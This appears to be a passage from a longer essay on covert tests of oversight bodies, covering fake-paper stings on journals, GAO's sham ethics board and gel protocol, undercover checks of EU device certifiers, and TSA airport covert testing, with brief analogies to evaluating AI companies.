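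By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted Bohannon's fake paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 29 seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering it. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 68%. The 20 undecided journals hardly affect this result, since the acceptance rate would have been 57% if they had all rejected the paper and 64% if they had all accepted it.

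An editor may reject a paper because it doesn't suit the journal, so a rejection doesn't prove that anyone noticed the errors. Bohannon found that only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and 16 of those 36 were accepted anyway. Reviewers who pointed out the flaws in writing can therefore account for at most 20 of the 98 rejections.

The overall acceptance rate also depends on how he chose the journals. He took 167 from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is meant to list respectable ones, and 121 from a librarian's blacklist of suspected "predatory" publishers, which take authors' money without providing proper review. Another 16 were on both lists. Among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on the blacklist accepted the paper, as did 45% of those in the directory. A tester who used only the directory would have reported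 a much lower rate, though still an alarming one.

Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open-access publishing* (2013) notes that *Science* called abuse "prevalent" while acknowledging that many open-access journals are legitimate. The results support the claim of prevalent abuse for the journals on these lists. They can't show that open access was the cause, because Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, pointed out that showing this would require a matched group of subscription journals, perhaps of similar age and impact. Harnad guessed that the open-access journals would still have done worse, but the omission looked awkward in *Science*, which sold subscriptions.

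### Trust, time and weak targets

The editors and their defenders had several complaints, which do not apply equally to all four tests. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), writing about the grievance studies project, argued that peer review relies on good faith and honesty, since reviewers look for mistakes and can't treat every author as a possible fraud. This excuses reviewers who miss invented data, but it is a poor defence of accepting bad arguments. Sokal, who had anticipated the complaint, granted that deception undermines trust among scholars. But he pointed out that his sources were real and his quotations accurate, and that an editor should judge an argument regardless of whether its author believes it. Bohannon invented his data, but reviewers did not need to suspect fraud to reject his work, because the experiments would have been worthless even if they had been carried out.

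The tests also took up volunteers' time. Times Higher Education published a complaint from a critic of the grievance studies project, who stressed that reviewing is unpaid and comes on top of other work. The 37 reviews that Lagerspetz counted contain about 38,000 words of advice on hoax papers. The burden falls mostly on journals that review submissions carefully, since a journal that accepts anything without review loses no time. Many journals accepted Bohannon's paper with no sign of having reviewed it, so his larger sample did not waste proportionately more expert labour.

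Publishing fake papers also does harm because other researchers may rely on them. Bohannon withdrew his paper whenever a journal accepted it, claiming he had found a serious error. The grievance studies team let four of its papers be published. Al-Gharbi suggests the team did this because critics of these fields are often told they don't understand them, which is harder to say to someone with several publications and a prize. But acceptance letters would have countered that reply almost as well. The team did decline four invitations to review other people's papers, saying it would have been unethical to accept.

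The complaint about weak targets applies fairly to *Cogent Social Sciences* and to part of Bohannon's sample. It has less force against the ranked journals of 2018, and almost none against the twelve that Peters and Ceci chose. Even at a suitable journal, the testers' summary may be open to challenge. *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about* (Phipps, 2018) reports that the editors of one targeted journal disputed the testers' account of its decision.

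### What happened to the testers and the journals

The dog park paper ended the grievance studies project. In July 2018 a Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship drew attention to it, and reporters found no trace of its author or her institute. When the journal asked for proof of identity, the testers decided that continuing would mean outright lying, and they confessed to *The Wall Street Journal*. Lagerspetz takes the episode as a sign that the scientific community usually detects fraud after publication. But mostly journalists and online critics of the field detected this one, and they began by checking the author rather than the data.

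Boghossian was the only member of the 2018 team with a full-time academic post, and his university, Portland State, investigated him. In November 2018 a committee there unanimously called the dog park article "an unambiguous example of research data fabrication", according to PSU Vanguard's *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review*. In December the university's institutional review board found that he had also done research on human subjects, the editors and reviewers, without seeking its approval. Sokal suffered no comparable penalty for his parody and went on to write two books about the issues it raised.

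Inside Higher Ed quotes the board's reasoning that the project was a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. Boghossian and his collaborators answered that there was "no way" to get consent from the people they were auditing. Sokal and the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Boghossian's defence. Times Higher Education's *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct* argued that he had fabricated data to criticise the publishing process, not to mislead readers. Two classicists replied that he was being inconsistent by presenting the project as a rigorous study while denying that it counted as a study for ethics review.

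For a tester at a university, the features that make a covert test informative, such as a systematic design and results that apply beyond one case, also bring it under the authority of the research ethics board. A single prank is easier to defend as satire, but it measures almost nothing. Asking the board first need not prevent a test. The boards that considered the résumé audit of 2016 and 2017 ruled that it was not human subjects research, even though it deceived employers.

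In July 2019 Portland State barred Boghossian from human-subjects research and sponsored research until he completed a training course he had failed to take, as reported in The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting ‘grievance studies’ hoaxes published*. He resigned in September 2021. OPB's *Longtime PSU instructor quits citing harassment lack of free speech* (2021) reports that he accused the university of staying silent while people harassed him and of acting only against him.

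The clearest changes at the journals were retractions of fake papers. *Gender, Place and Culture* retracted the dog park article after failing to confirm who had written it, and *Fat Studies* retracted the one on bodybuilding. Bohannon's test also led a trade association of open-access publishers to expel two members that had accepted his paper and put a third under review.

The grievance studies team had predicted that journals would respond by demanding identification from authors, and argued that this would spare editors embarrassment without improving their judgement. Identity checks would not have stopped all of the team's papers, because three of the seven that journals accepted carried the name of Richard Baldwin, a real academic who had agreed to lend the team his identity.

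## Fake medical devices sent to ethics boards and certifiers

Unlike journals, ethics boards and product certifiers decide what doctors may put into people's bodies, and others rely on those decisions without repeating the work behind them. In 2008 and 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested both the decisions of American ethics boards and the official credentials associated with them.

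A drug scandal led to the test. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing, a subcommittee had learned that a commercial institutional review board (IRB) let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Most IRBs had once belonged to universities and hospitals, but researchers were turning to independent boards, which are private and separate from the institution doing the research. The subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out whether these boards were approving studies without proper review and whether researchers shopped around for quick, cheap approval.

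### A fake board, a fake company and a fake gel

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) described the results to Congress as head of GAO's special investigations. His team first tested whether anyone could set up an IRB. They registered a fake one, with made-up officials and a mailbox for an office, through an online form at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The board's president was a three-legged dog called Trooper, and the invented names included April Phuls and Timothy Wittless.

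The investigators then advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised fast approval. Five real companies enquired, and a sixth sent in documents seeking approval to extend a trial involving invasive surgery to another clinic. The trial had private funding and involved no product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, so Trooper's board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency. A research coordinator later said the attraction was the low price and quick turnaround. GAO turned the work down and destroyed the documents.

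Next, GAO applied to HHS for an *assurance* on behalf of an invented device company. An assurance is a written promise that an organisation's research on people will follow federal ethical rules, and an organisation needs one before it can receive federal money for such research. The organisation also has to name the IRB that will review its studies, and GAO named its own invented board. HHS approved the application and listed the company in a public directory.

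Finally, the team wrote a protocol, the detailed plan of a study, for a gel called Adhesiabloc. Surgeons were to pour a litre of it into a woman's abdomen after an operation to help her heal. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said that GAO had based the protocol on a real product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections. Kutz testified that his team had altered it significantly. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards, with a forged medical licence and a false claim that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale.

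Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs, approved the study by seven votes to none. It had asked only for minor changes, mainly a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. The minutes of its meeting describe the gel as "probably very safe" and record that no risk assessment was necessary. The other two boards asked for much more, including the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, so the investigators gave up. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

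### Why it took all three parts

Each of the offices that GAO deceived could point to someone else who was supposed to catch the deception.

| Step | What the office looked at | Where it expected or assumed further checks |
|---|---|---|
| HHS registers the board | Whether the form is complete | The assurance application |
| HHS approves the assurance | Whether the application is complete and meets minimum standards | The application for federal money |
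| Coast approves the gel study | The protocol and consent form | The FDA's supposed clearance of the gel |

The head of HHS's research protection office told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the department had automated the process after its inspector general recommended, in 1998, a simple register and more attention to other safeguards. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten a day per employee. Although the law required HHS to consider whether the board named in an assurance was adequate, officials told GAO that they didn't check whether the information was true. They thought further evaluation wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff, because they expected dishonest applicants to be caught when they applied for grants.

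But a privately funded company never asks for a grant. GAO's company put its assurance number on its website, where the boards could see it. Representatives of one board that rejected the gel told Kutz's team the number had made the company more credible, because it meant HHS had recognised the company. The company could also have skipped the real boards and had Trooper's approve its study.

Together, the tests of the register and the boards showed that a credential issued without any check could help its holder win trust elsewhere. The register test alone would have found only some false entries in a harmless-looking list, and the board test only one careless company. An AI company may likewise win trust by advertising an agreement with an outside evaluator, if its customers take the agreement as proof that the evaluator found its models safe.

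GAO did not measure how much the assurance number helped, which would have required sending the protocol to some boards without it. All three boards dealt with the same company and number, and the board whose staff admitted the number impressed them still rejected the study. Even the supposed FDA clearance may not have been decisive at Coast. Stupak said the doctor who reviewed the study had written to his colleagues that a lack of FDA approval would not affect his recommendation.

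### What the boards' decisions measure

One of the three boards gave its approval, but three boards are too few to estimate how often boards miss a fake. GAO also chose boards that seemed to require less initial paperwork than others, so its sample probably leaned towards lenient ones. Kutz told the subcommittee that he could not say whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg".

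Choosing boards with light paperwork makes the sample a poor guide to the average board, but a dishonest company would look for light paperwork too. Suppose that one board in ten would approve a dangerous protocol. A company that applies to up to ten boards at random, stopping when one approves, has about a 65% chance of approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A company that can tell in advance which boards are lenient needs fewer attempts. When applicants can choose their reviewer and try again after a rejection, their chance of approval depends more on the most lenient board than on the average one.

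None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the invented researcher's career. The two stricter boards rejected the study because it looked dangerous and badly planned, without realising that it was fake. The miss rate in GAO's test was therefore one in three for an unsafe study and three in three for a false identity. The exact 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 29% to 100% (the lower limit is where p³ = 0.025). GAO did not send a well-written protocol under a false name, so nobody knows whether the stricter boards would have approved one. It also did not send a sound study from a genuine company, so it could not measure false alarms.

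According to Kutz, his team dealt with HHS and the boards only by e-mail, fax or online form. He acknowledged that a telephone call, a meeting or a site visit would have revealed that the investigators had neither medical expertise nor a clinic. The results are therefore weak evidence about boards that meet their applicants, as a university's board easily can. Coast disputed Kutz's account of how the team made contact, and in a press release reprinted by Applied Clinical Trials it accused GAO of making misleading telephone calls as well.

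Unlike most covert testers, GAO had access to the records of the decision. The minutes and the subcommittee's interviews showed that nobody at Coast had asked to see the data behind the safety claims, and that the board's chair had voted for the study without reading the whole protocol. Even with a sample of one, those facts are good evidence of a poor review, whereas the approval alone might have been an isolated mistake.

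### Coast's defence

Coast was the first to make the test public, announcing on 10 March 2009 that it had uncovered a fraudulent trial. The company attributed the discovery to a "routine audit" in *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (Coast IRB, 2009). Virginia had no record of the doctor's licence, the FDA had no record of the clearance number, and the trial's address was a strip mall.

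At the hearing on 26 March, Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, gave a different account under oath. He had looked into the trial after the subcommittee asked for documents about it, which was at least four months after the board had approved it. Stupak added that Dueber had told committee staff it took seconds to establish that the device was not real, and four or five hours to establish that the whole study was a sham. Coast offered its discovery as evidence of diligence, but it is better evidence that the board could have exposed the sham with a few hours of work before voting.

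Dueber's main complaint was that his government had defrauded an innocent company. He accused GAO of mail fraud, wire fraud and forging a state medical licence. He argued that only the executive branch may run undercover operations, and only with probable cause to suspect a crime. Medical Device Daily (2009) reported that Coast's lawyer thought the test breached the separation of powers, while Congress and GAO maintained that it was within their powers.

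This argument would suit a criminal investigation, but GAO was checking whether a safeguard worked. If testers first had to suspect a particular board of a crime, they could not test boards that are merely careless. The objection to the forged licence is stronger. Coast reported it to the Justice Department and the FBI, and Kutz testified that an FDA investigator was already working with a US attorney to bring charges against GAO's fictitious company. An employee or a scientist who forged the same document without a mandate from Congress would have been in real danger of prosecution. GAO could also have spared the FDA this work by telling one senior official there about the test in advance, much as some companies tell a trusted third party about a covert security test.

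Coast also pointed out that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Even if true, this is weak evidence of good reviewing, because a board that approves everything will also have a clean record as long as the studies it receives are safe. The costs to the company are more credible. Dueber said that Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. He would have preferred the committee to call a conference of industry leaders to discuss what needed fixing. That might have produced useful rules, but it could hardly have shown what Coast's board did with a study it believed to be real.

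Finally, Dueber defended the decision itself. A toxicologist's report that Coast had commissioned a few days before the hearing found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Stupak replied that the report covered only 2.5% of the gel and that nobody at Coast had asked what the other 97.5% was. Kutz said he lacked the expertise to judge the risk, and GAO had not verified what the two stricter boards said about it.

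GAO could have asked independent surgeons to assess the protocol beforehand. Because it didn't, its test was open to the kind of dispute that followed the grievance studies papers. The omission matters less here, because Coast's approval would have been careless even if the gel had turned out to be harmless. An IRB may approve a study only if it finds that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and Coast voted for this one without seeing any proof of the animal tests.

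### Closing one board

Members of both parties attacked Coast at the hearing and were almost as angry with the regulators. The officials from the FDA and HHS answered that they had not yet seen GAO's evidence. Less than three weeks later, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists five failings, including that the board had not determined whether the risks to subjects were minimised or reasonable. Coast, which was overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000 investigators, agreed to review no new studies of FDA-regulated products and to admit no new subjects to its ongoing ones. The Northwest Association for Biomedical Research (2009), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, called this the FDA's largest shutdown of an IRB to date.

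The FDA described its action as precautionary and said it had no specific knowledge that any real study lacked adequate protection. Coast promised to send a plan of corrections before 29 April, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Coast IRB suspends ops following GAO probe* (2009). *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) later reported that several large customers had left and that the company was closing. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009) noted that its trials had to move to other boards.

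Others in the business disagreed about how unusual Coast was. Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* quotes the medical director of a rival board, who insisted that Coast was not typical. A former FDA official told Katsnelson that a small number of independent boards were very careful, while others worked fast and believed whatever applicants told them. The FDA had sent Coast an earlier warning letter in March 2008 for breaking the rules on expedited reviews, but the company still did not review the gel carefully later that year.

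Closing Coast did not address the unchecked credentials, which came from HHS. Fourteen years later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that HHS had responded to the fake registration by adding disclaimers to its web pages. These warn that neither a registration nor an assurance means that the department has evaluated a board's competence. A careful reader will now trust the credential less, but HHS had not started to check the facts behind it.

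In 2023 officials were still not verifying the number of studies each board reported, although HHS and the FDA used those numbers to decide which boards to inspect. One organisation had entered the combined total for its eight boards under each one, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did.

Inspections were also rare, particularly at HHS. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA carried out about 133 a year, covering roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. HHS's research protection office averaged seven a year, covering less than 1% of its own. Over roughly the same period, independent boards' share of the drug research in the FDA's data rose from 25% to 48%. Until 2018 the HHS office was unsure of its authority over independent boards. It completed its first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations.

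More inspections would not necessarily have caught a board like Coast. The most common faults in the FDA's letters to boards after these inspections were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and Coast had minutes that recorded a unanimous vote. GAO found that neither agency had ever assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because there was no accepted way to measure this. It listed mock protocols as one possible method, since they would show whether a board can identify the ethical problems in a study. But if the board knew that the protocol was a mock one, its everyday reviews could be much worse than its review in the test, as the know-do gap among doctors suggests.

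HHS asked its advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), for recommendations and held public discussions. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new way of measuring effectiveness. As of December 2025, HHS had still not finished improving its data or working out how many inspections it needs, and it blamed staff cuts for the slow progress. The FDA had done more. It found that independent boards review about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. GAO based its 2023 review on records and interviews instead of new fake protocols, so it could not tell whether boards had become better at rejecting a study like the one Coast approved.

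### A banned hip and a bag of mandarins

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a high-risk device. The European Union leaves this decision to *notified bodies*, organisations that national governments have authorised to assess products, many of which are private companies (Cohen, 2012, *Notified bodies*). A device that passes gets a CE mark and can be sold throughout the EU. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which creates a conflict of interest. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict, because they worked for the factories they inspected.

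Journalists ran the best-known covert tests of this system. They were not insiders in any sense used here and had no power to demand a certifier's records. In 2012 the medical journal *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rubbed against each other, modelled on one that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide. Their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for price quotations.

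Medical Xpress reports that the hip "was passed as having an acceptable design", but it does not report how many of the 14 bodies assessed the file, so 14 can't be used as the denominator of a miss rate. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes the approvals, in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, as provisional, so a later stage might have stopped the hip.

The investigation produced better evidence about how certifiers compete for customers. They quoted prices from €2,750 to €50,000 and advertised their speed and success rates. An official at a Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and later defended it as fully compliant with the law. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and give advice on the application it would be judging, which European rules forbid. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen,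 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where undercover reporters posing as a Chinese device company discussed a European licence. What staff say to win a customer may differ from what their assessors would decide, but a regulator that inspected only finished files would never have heard these conversations.

The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten presented the net from a bag of mandarins to certifiers as a new pelvic mesh. Women had written to her television programme about severe pain from plastic mesh that surgeons had implanted to hold their pelvic organs in place. In *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), an interview by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, she recalls buying the mandarins, photographing the net as a mesh and taking it to certifiers with a hidden camera. They told her they saw no problem. The Medical Republic's *Are we all just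 medical implant guinea pigs?* reports that a notified body based in Austria gave this answer in 2015, after seeing a fake review of the scientific literature.

Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported that no notified body had ever issued a CE mark for the fruit net, because Schouten stopped before the end of the process. People often retell the story as if Europe had certified the net, and the French trade body for device makers objected. The correction is fair, because she had shown only that a certifier would encourage an absurd application, not that it would have approved one after a full assessment. Stopping early saved assessors' time and kept a false certificate out of circulation, but it made her test easy to rebut. GAO, by contrast, waited for Coast's final vote, so Coast could not claim that it would have noticed the problem later in its review.

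Schouten's test led to the Implant Files, an investigation that ICIJ published in 2018 with about 260 journalists in 36 countries. Like the insurance auditors, the journalists used records to estimate the scale of the problem. They analysed more than eight million device records to trace injuries, deaths and slow recalls.

The stings are harder to credit with changing the law. The European Commission proposed stricter rules for devices on 26 September 2012, according to EPHA, a public health alliance, and the *BMJ* published its investigation a month later. The stricter rules began to apply in May 2021, according to the Dutch public health institute RIVM. Schouten says investigating devices in Europe has become more difficult since the Implant Files, because new regulations restrict access to documents.

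Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies assess some high-risk AI, mainly certain biometric systems and systems built into products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, assess their own compliance. As passed in 2024, the Act's requirements were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

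## Undercover tests of airport security by government insiders

US airports have faced covert tests far more often than ethics boards have. Since 1990, government testers have repeatedly posed as passengers. They have worked for the agency that regulated or ran the screening, or for an inspector general, a government department's internal watchdog. Their record shows what happens to the findings of covert tests over decades.

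### The red team before 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its "red team" after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, to learn whether security rules worked in practice. Airlines were then responsible for screening and hired contractors to do it. The team had four to eight agents at a time and travelled to major airports in the United States and abroad.

The FAA's local offices ran their own tests, which could lead to penalties. These tests used simulated bombs that an X-ray operator could easily see, so that they would be fair to the airlines. The red team tried to make its tests as hard as a real attack. The same screeners could therefore do well in the local tests and badly in the red team's.

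In 1996 the team planned 60 tests of checked baggage screening in Frankfurt. Screeners missed all of the first 13 simulated bombs. The FAA paused the tests to let the airlines improve, resumed them a few months later, and abandoned them after 18 more misses. With a 9% detection rate, 31 straight misses would happen only about 5% of the time (0.91³¹ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate was probably lower.

Bogdan Dzakovic, who had joined the red team in 1995, went to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives disclosures from government whistleblowers. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed bad results to protect the airlines. The transportation department's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the findings to the president in March 2003.

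| Dzakovic's allegation | The inspector general's finding |
|---|---|
| Managers failed to use the team's results to improve security | Upheld, as gross mismanagement that endangered the public |
| Managers deliberately suppressed bad results | Not upheld |
| Managers told agents not to return to airports that did badly | Not upheld, because follow-up tests were not the team's job |
| The team dropped types of test that screeners kept failing | No such pattern in the team's records |
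| The team's manager ordered agents to give notice of visits | Confirmed for tests of one type of machine, but not as a cover-up |
| A manager told him to leave data out of a study of screening software | Not upheld, because testimony conflicted, though the study had other irregularities |

The inspector general found that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. FAA headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines but did not routinely share them with the local offices that were supposed to follow up, or track whether anyone had fixed the problems. In Frankfurt, officials retrained screeners after the tests, but nobody told the team. Special Counsel Elaine Kaplan concluded that aviation security had suffered equally whether managers suppressed the results or merely neglected them.

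The dispute over advance notice is harder to settle. In August 1999 the team's manager told agents to ask local FAA officials, before a visit, whether the airport's explosives detection machine was working and had a trained operator, because, he said, agents kept arriving to find machines out of service. The inspector general compared results before and after the change and found that the failure rate had risen slightly, which suggests that the warnings did not make the tests easier to pass. But Dzakovic replied that most agents had ignored the instruction and that the team had been switching to harder test objects at the time. If he was right, the warnings could easily have helped some airports pass without lowering the overall failure rate.

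After the attacks of September 2001, the government disbanded the red team and created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over screening. The TSA's head, Admiral James Loy, promised to discard what he called a "failed system" of reports that nobody acted on. He also kept every former member of the red team out of the new testing programme. Kaplan objected that the inspector general had faulted the managers, not the testers, and that Loy had not explained what happened to those managers. Dzakovic described his new job as make-work and had a retaliation complaint pending.

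### Sixty-seven misses in seventy tests

The best-known result, which was leaked, is that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests at dozens of airports, as ABC News reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. Officials later confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

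The miss rate is 96%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 99%. This rate describes the whole checkpoint rather than the staff alone. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that the inspector general was testing body scanners and their software as well as screeners. A screener who follows every rule can still fail the test if the scanner raises no alarm.

The figure also leaves out false alarms, which are a burden at this scale. TSA screened about 660 million passengers in fiscal year 2014, so wrongly stopping another 1% of them would mean 6.6 million more searches a year.

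Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson immediately reassigned TSA's acting head, according to a statement quoted in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015). He also ordered TSA to revise its screening procedures, brief the security directors of all its airports and retrain every screener and supervisor. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress the failures had surprised neither his office nor TSA, whose own covert tests had produced similar results. The department may therefore have acted more because the failures became public than because the tests had revealed them.

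The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017 and briefed Congress behind closed doors. TheBlaze's *TSA screeners failed to detect most test weapons in undercover operation* (2017) reports that an unnamed source told ABC News "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the failure rate was 80%. This doesn't establish an improvement from 96%, because the 80% figure is a reporter's guess that the source did not reject, and the two rounds may have differed in difficulty. Leaks are also a biased sample, because officials have more reason to leak a scandal than a good result.

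Publishing detection rates could help an attacker choose a target, which is a reason to keep them secret. But secrecy leaves the public dependent on leaks for the rates and on auditors with security clearance for everything else. GAO's auditors have seen the classified results but can publish only what they found about how TSA runs the tests and uses them.

### Fictitious weapons on real X-rays

Undercover tests are expensive because each needs a tester, a test object and a debriefing. TSA also uses a cheaper method, *threat image projection*, on the X-ray machines that check carry-on bags. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the operator is supposed to flag it. The system logs the response and, if the operator misses the item, immediately shows a message revealing it. Airport security directors review the scores every month and must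 send anyone who scores below a secret target for more training.

The great advantage of using software to show screeners images of fictitious items is the number of trials. Once the software is installed, an extra image costs almost nothing. If an operator sees 100 fictitious items in a month and misses 20, the 95% interval for that operator's miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%. GAO reports that TSA was running about 6,500 undercover tests a year in its main programme for checking whether screeners follow procedure. Spread over nearly 440 airports, that is about fifteen per airport, too few to judge individual screeners. At that rate, an average airport would need more than six years to collect 100 results for its entire staff.

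The projected image is less realistic than an undercover tester. It tests whether the operator notices a weapon on the screen, but not whether the body scanner works or whether a colleague searches the bag properly. The transportation department's inspector general noted in the Dzakovic case that the software was never meant to replace tests with realistic objects. Operators know that fictitious items appear, but not when. This is partly deliberate, because real bombs are so rare that an operator could work for years without seeing one, and TSA wants the images to keep operators alert. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites image projection as a precedent for planting flaws to test human reviewers at AI companies.

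Scores from different years are hard to compare. TSA may replace images that nearly everyone spots with harder ones, and it reviews images that people often miss to check whether they are unrealistically difficult. This improves training, but the average score could fall even if screeners' skill stayed the same.

TSA did not have all the scores. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no projection data. Some had installed new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so nobody was tested on them. Older machines could not upload results automatically, and some airports did not send them by hand. TSA had no procedure for identifying airports that had failed to report. By 2014 all the largest airports were reporting, but the smallest were generally missing more data than before, so a national average would have overrepresented large airports. GAO judged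 the data too incomplete to describe national trends, and TSA had never analysed them for that purpose.

### When the screeners know

Undercover tests are easier to give away than projection, because a screener can recognise the tester. Defense Daily described a case from a March 2009 report by the DHS inspector general, in which a message on an internal TSA network warned of covert testing and described the testers. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that someone had compromised the tests.

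Most tip-offs are probably less dramatic, such as a screener recognising the tester. TSA left many of its undercover tests to officials at each airport, who had to find testers the screeners would not recognise. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted in its 2016 review had trouble doing so. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than against local ones, and TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates were probably too high.

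TSA then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught a larger share of the items carried by local testers than of those carried by headquarters teams, and the gap was larger than TSA considered acceptable. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet TSA's standard.

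This pattern would appear if screeners recognized the testers, because staff who screen checked bags do not usually meet the passenger. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw the official in charge of the tests standing at the checkpoint during them, which could have alerted screeners. At another, a screener said that staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched and failed many headquarters tests. Recognition may not explain the whole gap, because about 80 local teams assembled their own test items, some of which may have been easier to spot.

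TSA reported the inflated local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of its performance.

The airport security directors who oversaw the local tests were also responsible for the screeners, so a high score reflected well on them. From fiscal year 2018, TSA included the gap between local and headquarters results in the directors' annual evaluations, so a director whose screeners did much better in the local tests would be marked down. This incentive is useful for any institution that tests itself, provided the outside tests remain secret.

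TSA's Inspection office, which ran a separate programme from headquarters, had already tightened its methods in 2016. It chose airports at random within size categories and told the local director only just before testing began. Its teams tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because they could not stop news of the tests from spreading. The office wrote its rules for excluding data before each set of tests, so that nobody could drop an inconvenient result afterwards, as Rosenhan did with one of his volunteers. It ran one scenario 280 times in fiscal year 2016, enough to estimate a miss rate to within about six percentage points.

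### Findings without repairs

Better tests improve security only if someone acts on the results. In 2008, GAO recommended that TSA record why screeners failed covert tests and systematically evaluate the resulting recommendations, and TSA agreed. In 2016, GAO found that TSA was sending airports recommendations every six months based on its local tests, but that directors were free to ignore them and headquarters did not check whether anyone had carried them out.

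In 2015 TSA created a process to make its offices cooperate in fixing serious weaknesses. The Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 none had been formally resolved through the process, although TSA had closed one after an office changed its policy. Some had waited months for anyone to take responsibility. TSA blamed staff changes and the complexity of the problems, and said it had put temporary measures in place for some of them. But the process had no deadlines, so nobody could tell whether a weakness remained unresolved because it was hard to fix or because it had been neglected. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) reported to Congress in June 2019 that four rounds of covert tests since 2014 had continued to find "persistent and troubling problems".

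TSA also struggled to learn why screeners failed. After each miss, testers had to decide whether the screener didn't know the procedure, performed it badly or didn't treat it as important. Each cause needs a different remedy, as with the doctors who knew how to diagnose tuberculosis but often failed to do so. In most of the failures that GAO observed, the headquarters testers chose the same explanation, and they said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two.

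When TSA did analyse its results, it could improve screening. In early 2016 it found from covert tests that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of object. It tried new procedures, including asking passengers to take larger electronic devices out of their bags, and introduced them nationwide after finding that detection improved. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) found that TSA had also updated its training since 2015 to address risks that covert tests had revealed.

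By late 2020 TSA had carried out all nine recommendations from GAO's 2019 review. It had concluded that neither its local nor its headquarters test results were reliable enough for national analysis, and in March 2020 it began a new programme, Index Testing, with specially trained teams and standard test items. TSA must now put an office in charge of each serious weakness within 60 days, and it reports missed deadlines to senior officials. GAO closed its recommendations because TSA had adopted these measures, but the detection rates are still classified, so the public can't tell whether screeners now catch more weapons.

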